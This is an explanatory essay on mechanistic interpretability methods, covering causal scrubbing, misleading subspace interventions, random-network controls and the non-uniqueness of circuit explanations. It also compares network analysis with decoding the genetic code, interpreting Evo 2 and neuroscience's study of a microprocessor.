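A score of 87% is uninformative without the method that produced it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this the first of six principles it proposes for the field. Before inferring any mechanism, it argues, researchers should ask how far their interpretation depends on how they measured. For the indirect-object circuit, they have to decide whether the task includes working out that the next word should be a name. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over three-name sentences preserves that step, while setting them to zero may remove it.

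### Causal scrubbing

The scores so far compare only outputs, so they would be the same if Wang and colleagues had found the right heads but misdescribed what they do. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that also checks the descriptions. Researchers work out from an explanation which changes inside the network should make no difference, then make as many of those changes as possible at once.

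One of its examples is a network that takes three numbers. According to the explanation under test, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two answers with "or", and part C doesn't affect the result. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Part A should give the same answer for both, so we can run the network on the first input with A's activation from the second, and the output should stay the same. We can't do this with B, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. We can do it with D, because "or" gives "yes" both times. We can give C its activation from any input.

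The full procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input. For each part that the explanation mentions, it randomly picks another input on which the explanation assigns that part the same value, then repeats this for the parts that feed into it. Parts that supposedly don't matter get activations from a random input. The explanation passes if the network performs about as well as before, on average over many runs.

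This test complements the interchange interventions used to test causal abstraction. In an interchange intervention, a researcher changes the value of a variable and checks that the output changes as predicted. Here, she keeps the value the same and checks that the output does not change. Redwood Research prefers resampling activations to replacing them with zeros or averages because calling a part unimportant usually means that it carries no relevant information. The network may still need that part, since later parts may rely on its typical level of activity.

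Redwood Research concedes that the test cannot eliminate every wrong explanation, because it checks only whether the explanation sorts inputs into the right groups. Vague explanations also pass easily, because they allow few changes. The explanation "the output depends on the whole input" allows none, so it always passes. The researchers suggest starting with a broad explanation and adding detail while watching the score.

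### Interventions that open an unused pathway

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2·h2 + h3

Only h3 carries x to the output, because the output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 would affect it but is always 0. The sum h1 + h2 defines a direction in activation space. Copying along this direction replaces the sum and leaves the difference h1 − h2 unchanged. The hidden state is (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5. Copying along the direction from the second state into the first changes the sum to 5 and keeps the difference at 1, so the new state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

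Copying the direction leaves h3 at 1. The intervention instead uses the variation in h1, which normally has no effect, to switch on h2, which is normally inactive. This has the same effect as changing the input, which makes the direction look as if it represents x.

The researchers found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They searched an MLP layer, which Wang and colleagues had found did not contribute significantly to the task, for the signal about which of the two names comes first. They trained a single direction so that copying the activation along it, from a sentence with the names in the other order, would make the model favour the wrong name. This removed 46.7% of the preference for the right name, whereas copying the layer's entire activations made that preference 8% stronger. The layer's output weights map at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space to zero, and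 when the researchers removed that part from their direction, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction trained on the residual stream more than cancelled the preference for the right name, with or without the part that later weights map to zero.

This diagnosis can be disputed. In the three-neuron network, a different choice of axes for the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that in a real transformer it would mean mixing activations from different components. One could also argue that the MLP layer does represent the order of the names, in two directions whose effects cancel. They find this implausible because, by their argument, almost every MLP layer between two components that pass on a feature would then contain such a pair.

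Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. If a state is split into two perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying both. So if one part has three times the effect of the whole, the other must push the output back by about twice the whole's effect. The first part's larger effect doesn't mean that it represents the concept more purely. The usual training method looks for directions that move the output as far as possible, so it tends to find such parts. Just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, copying along one trained direction moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Training the direction to match the real effect removed most of the excess across fourteen models. Tanyel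 and Ayvaz recommend copying the whole state as a standard comparison, since it involves no training.

### Labels that fit only the examples inspected

Researchers often name a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but the result depends on which texts they search. Makelov and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and others (2021), who found that a neuron's strongest examples can suggest conflicting labels in different datasets. For instance, if a neuron responds to both ships and film titles, researchers who search only film reviews will see what looks like a neuron for films and will find no examples that reveal the mistake.

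Heads in a circuit can be mislabelled in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' original sentences, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second mention of the subject, as their name suggests. In the sentences with two Marys, they also attended to the second "Mary". The original sentences couldn't have shown this because none of them repeated the indirect object. The description "attends to a name that has occurred before" might fit both sets, but Wang and colleagues didn't investigate further.

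### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small regions of the salmon's brain whose signals predicted what was in the photographs. The analysis hadn't corrected for the very large number of regions that a scan covers. If each region has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a thousand regions will produce about fifty false alarms.

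*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration by running 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights, a network that has learned nothing. Many components of the activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was favourable, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the spurious correlations, but it doesn't help when a finding clearly exceeds chance and is just as strong in a random network. Heap and colleagues report this problem for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

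The obvious safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If a probe does equally well on both networks, its success is not evidence that the trained network learned anything, though that network may still use the information. This control takes little extra work, and neuroscientists have nothing comparable. Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers, or use a copy from partway through training, to find where or when a result first appears.

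### Two programs in one network

Even a careful test may fail to single out one explanation. Programs 1 and 2 both add three numbers, but one starts with a + b and the other with b + c. An interchange intervention distinguishes them if the network computes only one of these sums. But a network could instead hold a, b and c in three hidden neurons and add them all at once in its output. Suppose the input is (1, 2, 3), and the intervention gives the first two neurons the sum they have on (2, 4, 7) while keeping their difference unchanged. The hidden state becomes (2.5, 3.5, 3) and the output is 9, which matches Program 1 under the same intervention on a + b. If the intervention is applied to the second and third neurons instead, the state becomes (1, 5, 6) and the output is 12, which matches Program 2 under the same intervention on b + c. Both programs match this network on every pair of inputs,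 although it never adds two of the numbers before the third.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough for a computer to go through almost every possible explanation. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it in two ways.

One search started from circuits. The researchers listed every subset of the network's neurons and connections, and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as "and" and "or", requiring each gate to agree with the neuron's activations. They found 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

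In the other search, they started from two algorithms for computing XOR, "at least one input is on, but not both" and "only the first is on, or only the second is", and looked for groups of neurons that could play the role of each intermediate step. They found 159 assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. A single network therefore passed the test for both algorithms, which are essentially the ones that the hand-built XOR networks follow, one each.

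When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but there was still more than one.

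Some of this abundance probably comes from requiring that each neuron be described as a logic gate. In the two-neuron XOR network, h1 is 0, 1 or 2. If we put the cutoff between 0 and 1, h1 is an "or" gate, and if we put it between 1 and 2, it is an "and" gate. Both readings fit its activations, so they count as rival explanations, but "h1 counts the inputs that are on" covers both. The 85 circuits are harder to explain this way. Each can do the task alone, like the two routes that make a faithful circuit incomplete, and it isn't obvious which of them we should say the full network uses.

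### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of neurons, and most other researchers match them to directions or subspaces, which are linear functions of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between network and algorithm to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly.

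Two of the assumptions show how this is possible. Different inputs must produce different activations in each layer, and each layer must be able to lead to every possible output. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activations and calculate any variable of the algorithm from it. For an intervention, the map can supply activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The match is perfect because the map contains the algorithm. (The two-neuron XOR network fails the first assumption, since it gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden state.)

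They also found such maps in practice. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task. So did the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. An algorithm for choosing the right name therefore passed the test as an explanation of networks that don't choose it.

### Narrowing the choice

One response is to allow only linear maps, for which the proof doesn't hold. But this assumes that networks encode information linearly, which some experiments contradict. A linear map will miss a variable stored in some other form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. As the Pythia models in their experiments trained, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match. This suggests a compromise, which is to report how complex a map has to be and compare that with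 an untrained network. Doing so would help expose algorithms a network doesn't implement, but it wouldn't have helped with the network that adds three numbers, where both programs passed with linear maps.

Preferring the simplest explanation can also leave more than one candidate, as with Programs 1 and 2, which are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether one should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

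A more promising approach is to use rival explanations to predict the results of new interventions, then check those predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations fit. Sometimes the criteria for an explanation are too loose, as when many probes fit the same labels, and stricter criteria can help. In other cases the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient, and only more targeted interventions can tell them apart. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state which operation they think a component performs, and to use that to predict which later quantities should change and which shouldn't.

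Wang and colleagues had done something like this for the S-inhibition heads. These heads could make the name movers avoid "John" by passing on either the name itself or its position in the sentence. The researchers altered the inputs so that one kind of information stayed correct while the other was reversed. Both kinds mattered, but position mattered more, which an ordinary knockout could not have shown.

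The network may react to a new intervention, as GPT-2 small does when its backup heads take over from the name movers, and the experiment then partly measures the reaction. No practical number of interventions can rule out every alternative explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter version of causal abstraction in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out, but this would be very hard to do for a large model.

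Another option is to accept that several descriptions may be valid. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also cite Wu and others, who argued in reply to Makelov and colleagues that a trained direction is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable when control is the goal. But unlike the two formulations of mechanics, two explanations of a network may agree only on the cases someone has tried. For example, a table of 1,000 sums and a program that adds give the same answers for every sum in the table, but only the program can answer the rest.

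Hu and colleagues suggest using the disagreement by looking for what stays the same across training runs, model sizes and levels of description. In work they cite, the algorithm a circuit carries out remained fairly stable while the components that carried it out changed. Similarly, separately trained sparse autoencoders learned different individual features but much the same subspaces. They report no experiments with this framework, but one can apply it to the network that adds three numbers. Programs 1 and 2 both compute a + b + c and differ only in which addition comes first, but the network adds all three numbers in one step, so there is no order to discover.

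## Is it like reading a genome?

Nobody designed DNA, but in the 1960s biologists worked out the genetic code, the rule by which cells turn this long string of symbols into proteins.

DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical base, abbreviated A, C, G and T. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and cells normally use 20 kinds. A cell reads the protein-coding part of a gene three bases at a time, and each group of three, called a codon, stands for one amino acid or marks the end of the protein. Pairs of bases would give only 16 combinations, too few for 20 amino acids. Triples give 64, so most amino acids have several codons. For example, the sequence ATGTTTTGGTAA divides into ATG, TTT, TGG and TAA, which stand for methionine, phenylalanine, tryptophan and stop.

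Before reading a gene, the cell copies it into RNA, which has the base U in place of T. In 1961, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made RNA that consisted only of U and added it to an extract of bacterial cells. The mixture produced a chain of phenylalanine and nothing else, so UUU (TTT in DNA) had to stand for phenylalanine. By 1966, biologists had filled in the other codons. The table is the same in nearly all life, with a few exceptions:

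| Codon | Most organisms | Mycoplasma bacteria | Some ciliates (single-celled organisms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | phenylalanine | phenylalanine | phenylalanine |
| TGG | tryptophan | tryptophan | tryptophan |
| TGA | stop | tryptophan | stop |
| TAA | stop | stop | glutamine |
| TAG | stop | stop | glutamine |

### Why there can be a table

Cells have separate machinery for translation. Small molecules called tRNAs match a codon at one end and carry an amino acid at the other, and a larger structure, the ribosome, joins the amino acids together. The same tRNAs serve every gene, so TTT means phenylalanine wherever the cell reads it as a codon. A network also runs on fixed machinery, which multiplies and adds, but this only turns weights into activations, and people still have to work out what the activations represent. The same weight can therefore do different things in different places.

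The symbols in DNA are also discrete, and codons all have the same length. Computers store weights as discrete values too (a 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values). But these values don't work as symbols, because rescaling a neuron's weights, as with h2 in the XOR network, can leave every output the same.

Finally, all known organisms inherited the genetic code from a common ancestor. A mutation that gave a codon a new meaning would alter every protein whose gene contains it, usually with fatal results, so the code has hardly changed in billions of years. Separately trained networks start from different random numbers, so they don't inherit a shared code. (Models fine-tuned from the same base model do, because they start from the same weights.) If separately trained networks share a code, similar training must have led them to it.

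### Do networks share a code?

When researchers retrained a sparse autoencoder on the same language model with a new random seed, only 30% of its dictionary items recurred. The language model hadn't changed, so the disagreement came from the autoencoder and doesn't count against a shared code. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 items each, and counted how often an item from one run had a close match in the others.

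Most items recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average item had a match in about 75% of runs. This share depends on the model, the autoencoder and the matching rule, so it doesn't contradict the 30%. The stable items carried most of the information the language model needed for its predictions. The unstable items were active less often, but removing four times as many of them, which roughly made up for that difference, still did much less damage than removing the stable ones. The unstable items tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. They also covered much the same subspaces in every run, which suggests that the autoencoders found the same region of activation space but used different axes to describe it.

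Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tested the more relevant question with four language models from different developers, each with about a billion weights. They trained a single dictionary for all four, but gave each model its own encoder, which turned its activations into item strengths, and its own decoder, which turned the strengths back into activations. On average, the reconstructions captured 80.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1% for a separate dictionary per model. Item strengths computed from one model could also reconstruct another's activations. For example, strengths from Qwen3 captured 73.8% of the variance in Llama 3.2's activations, while Llama's own captured 78.5%.

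Training produced some of this agreement, because it rewarded reconstructing one model from another and made all four use the same items for a given piece of text. But the researchers did not train the dictionary to give items the same meaning in each model, and a label written for an item still tended to fit all four. They could also add new models without changing the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested, and note that researchers dispute how far networks converge in general.

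Even a perfect shared dictionary would not be much like the genetic code, because each item has a different direction in each model, and researchers have to train a new encoder and decoder to find it. It is as if all species used the same 20 amino acids but each had its own codon table. A biologist could expect to find phenylalanine in a newly discovered species, but would have to repeat Nirenberg's experiments to learn which codons encode it.

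### Sequence, code and function

Neither the codon table nor the sequence was enough for biologists to work out what the genome does. Researchers published drafts of the human genome in 2001 and a complete sequence in 2022 (apart from the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023). Interpretability researchers start with the equivalent of the complete sequence, since they have every weight of a network as soon as training ends.

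Only about 2% of human DNA codes for protein, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, and researchers are still working out how the rest regulates genes. A liver cell and a nerve cell have essentially the same DNA but use different genes. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, call the code for proteins linear and direct, but say that the sequences controlling when and where a cell makes them are "not a cipher at all". On their account, these sequences directly encode only how strongly various molecules bind to them. A sequence's effect therefore depends on which molecules are present, which depends on what other genes are doing. A neural network's weights are more like these regulatory sequences than like protein-coding ones.

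Biologists also disagree about what it means for DNA to have a function. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a consortium that catalogues the working parts of the human genome, announced that it had assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. A stretch of DNA counted if the researchers detected certain kinds of activity in at least one type of cell, such as the cell copying the stretch into RNA or a protein binding to it.

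Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013, in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, that activity isn't the same as function. They defined the function of a piece of DNA as an effect for which natural selection has preserved it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. Selection appears to preserve less than 10% of the human genome. If 80% were functional, Graur and colleagues argued, then at least 70% of the genome would have to perform functions that no mutation could damage. Members of ENCODE answered in 2014 that comparisons between species can miss functions that evolved recently, and that biochemical, genetic and evolutionary evidence complement one another.

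A probe provides evidence much like ENCODE's, since it can read information from a neuron that contributes nothing to the output. Harding's criterion of use excludes such neurons. But the criterion is weaker than Graur's definition, because a state can contribute to a network's answers now even if training didn't preserve it for that reason.

A researcher can easily test whether part of a network currently contributes by switching it off and running the network again. The same kind of test takes far more work in cells. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) draws on an experiment by Liang and others (2024), who suppressed thousands of RNAs that don't code for protein in five lines of human cells. They found that 778 of these RNAs were essential in at least one line, including 46 that were essential in all five, while more than 5,000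 were essential in none. ENCODE's standard counts DNA as functional if a cell copies it into RNA, so the DNA behind all of these RNAs would count, but most of it seems dispensable, at least for cells in a dish.

### Genes in combination

Even a complete list of what each gene does would not be enough to predict an organism's traits. A 2022 study of 5.4 million people linked about 12,000 genetic variants to height, nearly all with tiny effects. That would be manageable if we could always add the effects up, but some genes change what others do. In Labradors, one gene determines whether the dark pigment is black or brown, and another determines whether dark pigment reaches the coat at all. If it doesn't, the dog is yellow whichever version of the first gene it has, so the first gene's effect on coat color depends on the second.

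Redundancy causes a similar problem. Geneticists can delete most of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes one at a time without killing the cell, but deleting some pairs of these genes together kills it. Knocking out the name mover heads in GPT-2 small likewise had little effect, because backup heads took over. Testing parts one by one misses such cases, and testing combinations soon becomes impractical, since 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs and a million neurons form about 500 billion.

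### What does the genome correspond to?

So far the comparison has treated DNA as the counterpart of a network's weights. Lillicrap and Kording instead compare it to the training recipe, meaning the architecture, the learning rule and the measure of error that training reduces. They point out that human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, and that most of our 20,000 or so genes probably carry no information specific to the brain. Adults know many things about balloons, such as that clowns often hold them, that presumably nobody is born knowing. They learn these things from the world, as a network learns from its training data. The genome specifies the brain's anatomy and how it learns.

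They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works. The recipe for learning is short enough for people to understand, and someone who understands it can adapt it to new tasks, whereas the weights of a trained image classifier are of little use beyond classifying those images.

This is a good argument that the recipe is easier to understand than the trained network. It doesn't help much with questions about a particular network, because the same recipe produces different networks from different data, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can take in the data as a whole. A developer who wants to know why a language model gave a dangerous answer already has the recipe and needs to know what training produced.

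Mitchell and Cheney see the genome as closer to the weights. They reject the popular idea that it is a blueprint, because a blueprint has a part for each part of the finished object and doesn't include instructions for building it. They think "program" wrongly implies an explicit series of instructions. They find "recipe", as for a cake, better because a recipe sets up conditions under which physics and chemistry produce much of the result, but too vague to build a theory on.

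Their alternative comes from a type of network called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses pictures, of horses for example, into short lists of numbers called latent variables. Its decoder expands such lists into pictures, including some of horses that were never in the training data. In their analogy, evolution does the encoding, DNA holds the latent variables, and the growing embryo is the decoder. Most stretches of DNA don't correspond to a body part, just as a single latent variable needn't correspond to a leg or a mane. This would explain why so many genes affect height. The analogy is weakest at the decoder, because an autoencoder's decoder stays fixed after training, while an embryo keeps building its decoder as it grows and changes which parts of the DNA are accessible. Mitchell and Cheney leave open what physical elements make up the latent variables.

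Both comparisons hold for part of what a genome does. Evolution shaped the genome by trial and error over many generations, much as training shapes weights. But during one animal's life its genome stays largely the same while its brain learns, which is more like the recipe. The sizes don't fit either comparison well:

| | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Codon table (64 entries, 21 possible meanings) | 281 bits |
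| Human genome (3 billion base pairs, 2 bits each) | 6 billion bits |
| Network with 40 billion 16-bit weights | 640 billion bits |
| Network with a trillion 16-bit weights | 16 trillion bits |

A network with a trillion weights takes up about 2,700 times as many bits as the human genome, while the code that trains a small language model can fit into 200 lines. The ratio doesn't account for how far the genome or the weights could be compressed. Biologists completely decoded the 281-bit codon table, not the genome.

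### A network trained on DNA

Evo 2, which Brixi and colleagues released in February 2025, is a network that predicts the next base in a DNA sequence. They trained it on 9.3 trillion base pairs from all domains of life, without labels marking where genes begin or end. To see what it had learned, they changed single bases near the starts of genes and measured how much each change lowered the probability the network gave the sequence. Changes to the first codon had a strong effect. After that codon, the effect followed a repeating three-base pattern and was weakest at the third base of each codon, as expected, since codons for the same amino acid often differ only there. The network also distinguished the three sets of stop codons in the first table, although it needed 4,000 to 8,000 bases of surrounding DNA to recognise the ciliate version.

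These results concern the network's predictions. To look inside, researchers from Goodfire and their collaborators trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 items on layer 26 of the smaller version of Evo 2, which has 7 billion weights and 32 layers. In human genes, they found one item each for coding regions, introns, the starts of exons and the ends of exons. Introns are non-coding stretches that interrupt most genes in animals and plants. The cell cuts them out of the RNA copy and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. The short sequences at the boundaries aren't enough to locate exons, according to *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model*, so finding exons takes more than matching a fixed pattern.

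They found these by comparing activations with the reference annotations, the maps on which biologists have marked the known parts of the genome. In 50 exon-rich segments of chromosome 1, every item gained its activation at each base inside the marked region and lost three times its activation at each base outside it. The researchers inspected the items that most often scored highest and chose one for each kind of region. Then they tested these on 1,000 human genes using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of an item's active bases that lie in the right region) and recall (the share of the region where the item is active):

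F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, an item is active on 100 bases, 80 of them in exons, and the exons contain 160 bases in total. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, which displays items for bacterial genomes, describes many of the items' F1 scores as very high.

The test was not entirely independent of the items. For the exon-start item, the researchers counted the first 25 bases of an exon as the right answer, a length they chose after seeing where the item tended to be active. They also applied the four items to a woolly mammoth gene, which was not in Evo 2's training data, and the items picked out its exons and introns. But the African elephant was in the training data, and the researchers had taken the mammoth's exon positions from the elephant's.

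Knowing the codon table also let the researchers run a test with mutations whose effects on the protein they could predict in advance. If we delete one T from the sequence ATGTTTTGGTAA, the codons become ATG, TTT and GGT, with AA left over. Tryptophan turns into glycine and the stop codon disappears. Biologists call this a frameshift, and it usually ruins the protein. The researchers introduced such mutations into human genes and found an item that became active just after frameshifts and premature stop codons, and was much less active after milder changes.

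The researchers also changed the input to test what one item in Evo 2 responds to. The item is active on prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome, and on the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. It stayed active when the researchers scrambled the stored fragments, but it lost this pattern when they replaced each repeat with a different scrambled sequence. Its activity on the fragments therefore depends on the arrangement of the DNA, not on memorised viral sequences.

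Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the same item on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only on prophages, while in others it was noisy. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the item scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for the best conventional program. They also compared several other DNA models with copies that had random weights, because some earlier studies had found that trained DNA models did no better than random ones. On short DNA fragments, probes on one trained model scored 0.951 and probes on its random copy scored 0.583, so training did make a difference.

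Text models have nothing like the reference annotations for genomes, so researchers usually label an item to fit the passages that activate it most. Genome annotations come from separate work, much of it older than Evo 2, so researchers can count an item's mistakes against them, as they could with the board in Othello-GPT. Researchers also need annotations more for DNA than for text, because even experts struggle to read DNA directly, according to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*.

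Even if an item matches the annotations, Evo 2 may not use it. Goodfire tried changing items to steer the DNA that the network produces, but had only early results and found Evo 2 considerably harder to steer than a language model.

The annotations are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two DNA models had marked as prophages but the reference data had not, and judged 22 to be likely prophages. An item that matches no annotation might represent something biologists haven't discovered, or it might be an artefact of the autoencoder. Finding out which would take laboratory experiments.

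## Is it like studying a brain or an unknown organism?

Many interpretability methods have older counterparts in neuroscience. Neuroscientists damage part of an animal's brain and watch what the animal can no longer do, much as interpretability researchers ablate an attention head. Neuroscientists also record which sights or sounds make a brain cell active, while interpretability researchers search for the text that activates an artificial neuron. But nobody understands a brain well enough to check whether the neuroscience methods give the right answers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried those methods on a computer chip with a design that engineers understand completely.

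### Three games on a simulated chip

The chip was the MOS 6502, a processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had already removed its casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. That team's simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each game, mostly the start-up, and could see the state of every transistor.

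They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because students learn how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. One of these parts, the arithmetic logic unit, adds and subtracts numbers held in small stores called registers. It contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. They wanted to see how much of this hierarchy the methods would recover.

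For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of forcing a transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated total.) The 186 transistors that each stopped only one game when broken perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. In a brain, they might be mistaken for Donkey Kong cells or Space Invaders cells. If only one of the games uses a certain instruction before its first frame, breaking a transistor that the instruction needs will stop only that game. If a fourth game also used that instruction, the transistor would no longer seem specific to one game.

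The other methods did no better:

| Method | What it found | How that compares with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as ones that store a state | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves | Transistors whose switching rate depends on the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
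| Correlations | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination across 64 transistors | The pattern resembles recordings from brains but reveals no function |
| Average activity by region | Rhythms that differ from region to region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | Some influences between regions | Some are real, one is false and one is missing |
| Dimensionality reduction | Six patterns of activity, some matching the clock and the read-write signal | The signals are real but don't explain how the chip processes information |

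Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. But it wrongly indicated that two parts of the decoder communicated during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall.

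Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning curves reflect differences between stages of a game, which change both the brightness of the screen and the activity of unrelated transistors. A probe could be misled in the same way. Interventions such as the lesion study can also mislead. Each of that study's results was correct, but it described the behaviour wrongly, because no part of the chip has the job of playing Donkey Kong.

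### A better analysis of the chip

The researchers already had all the data, so more would not have helped much. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. Jonas and Kording similarly say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They would also have liked to control the code so that the chip performed the same operation at every step, and to use methods that look for a hierarchy or compare several processors.

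Suppose a researcher suspects that the chip has an adder. A one-bit adder has three inputs: a digit from each number and a carry from the column before. Its sum output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on, and its carry output is 1 when at least two are. These rules fit in a table with only eight rows, so a computer could simulate many small groups of connected transistors and pick out those that match the table. Eight matching groups in a chain, each passing its carry to the next, would probably add two 8-bit numbers.

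The researcher could then test this account with an interchange intervention. While the chip adds 3 and 1, she replaces the first carry, which is 1, with the first carry from adding 2 and 1, which is 0. If the account is right, the chip should output 2 instead of 4. Lesions would also be easier to interpret with a program that only adds.

Engineers have developed methods along these lines. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) cites work on extracting functional modules from an unlabelled list of gates, including a template-based approach. Chip designers reuse existing modules, as *Reverse Engineering the Fly Brain Using FlyCircuit Database* (2024) points out, and this helps such searches. Researchers know little about the modules of a fly's brain, so the paper groups similar neurons together instead and arrives at 17 candidate modules, whose functions still have to be established.

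A neural network may also lack the kind of modules that reverse engineering relies on. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) notes that the method assumes a one-to-one match between physical parts and functions. An adder on a chip fits that assumption, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't, because it responds to several unrelated features.

### The broken radio

An essay by a molecular biologist, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), inspired the chip study. Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves, a field that was producing about 10,000 papers a year, and he worried that the more facts biologists collected, the less they understood. So he imagined them trying to repair an old transistor radio with their usual methods.

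In Lazebnik's story, the biologists buy many working radios, open them and sort the components by shape and colour. Then they remove components one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a certain wire, which leads to a long extendable object, and they name this object the Most Important Component. A student finds another object that matters just as much and calls it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. (Presumably the objects are two antennas for different wavebands.)

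Eventually the biologists have a catalogue of every component, every connection and the effect of every removal. They can use it to replace a part that has visibly burnt out, but they probably can't repair a radio in which several components are out of tune, because those components look normal and have normal connections. A faulty neural network is usually more like the out-of-tune radio, since nothing about an individual weight shows that it is wrong.

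Lazebnik thinks an engineer could repair the radio because engineers have a formal language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives quantities, such as a capacitor's capacitance, so engineers can calculate what the circuit will do. They can also recognise an amplifier in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. Biologists' diagrams, which often show a favourite protein in the middle with arrows in all directions, rarely allow precise predictions.

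The weights already give interpretability researchers an exact description of every neuron. Jonas and Kording had an equally exact description of the chip, and their methods still failed. Researchers therefore need Lazebnik's formal language for its vocabulary of larger units, such as "amplifier". *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to both the radio and the chip by defining reverse engineering as faithful summarisation. The summary must represent the computation correctly and be short, so a complete list of transistors would not be enough.

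### Trying the methods on artificial networks

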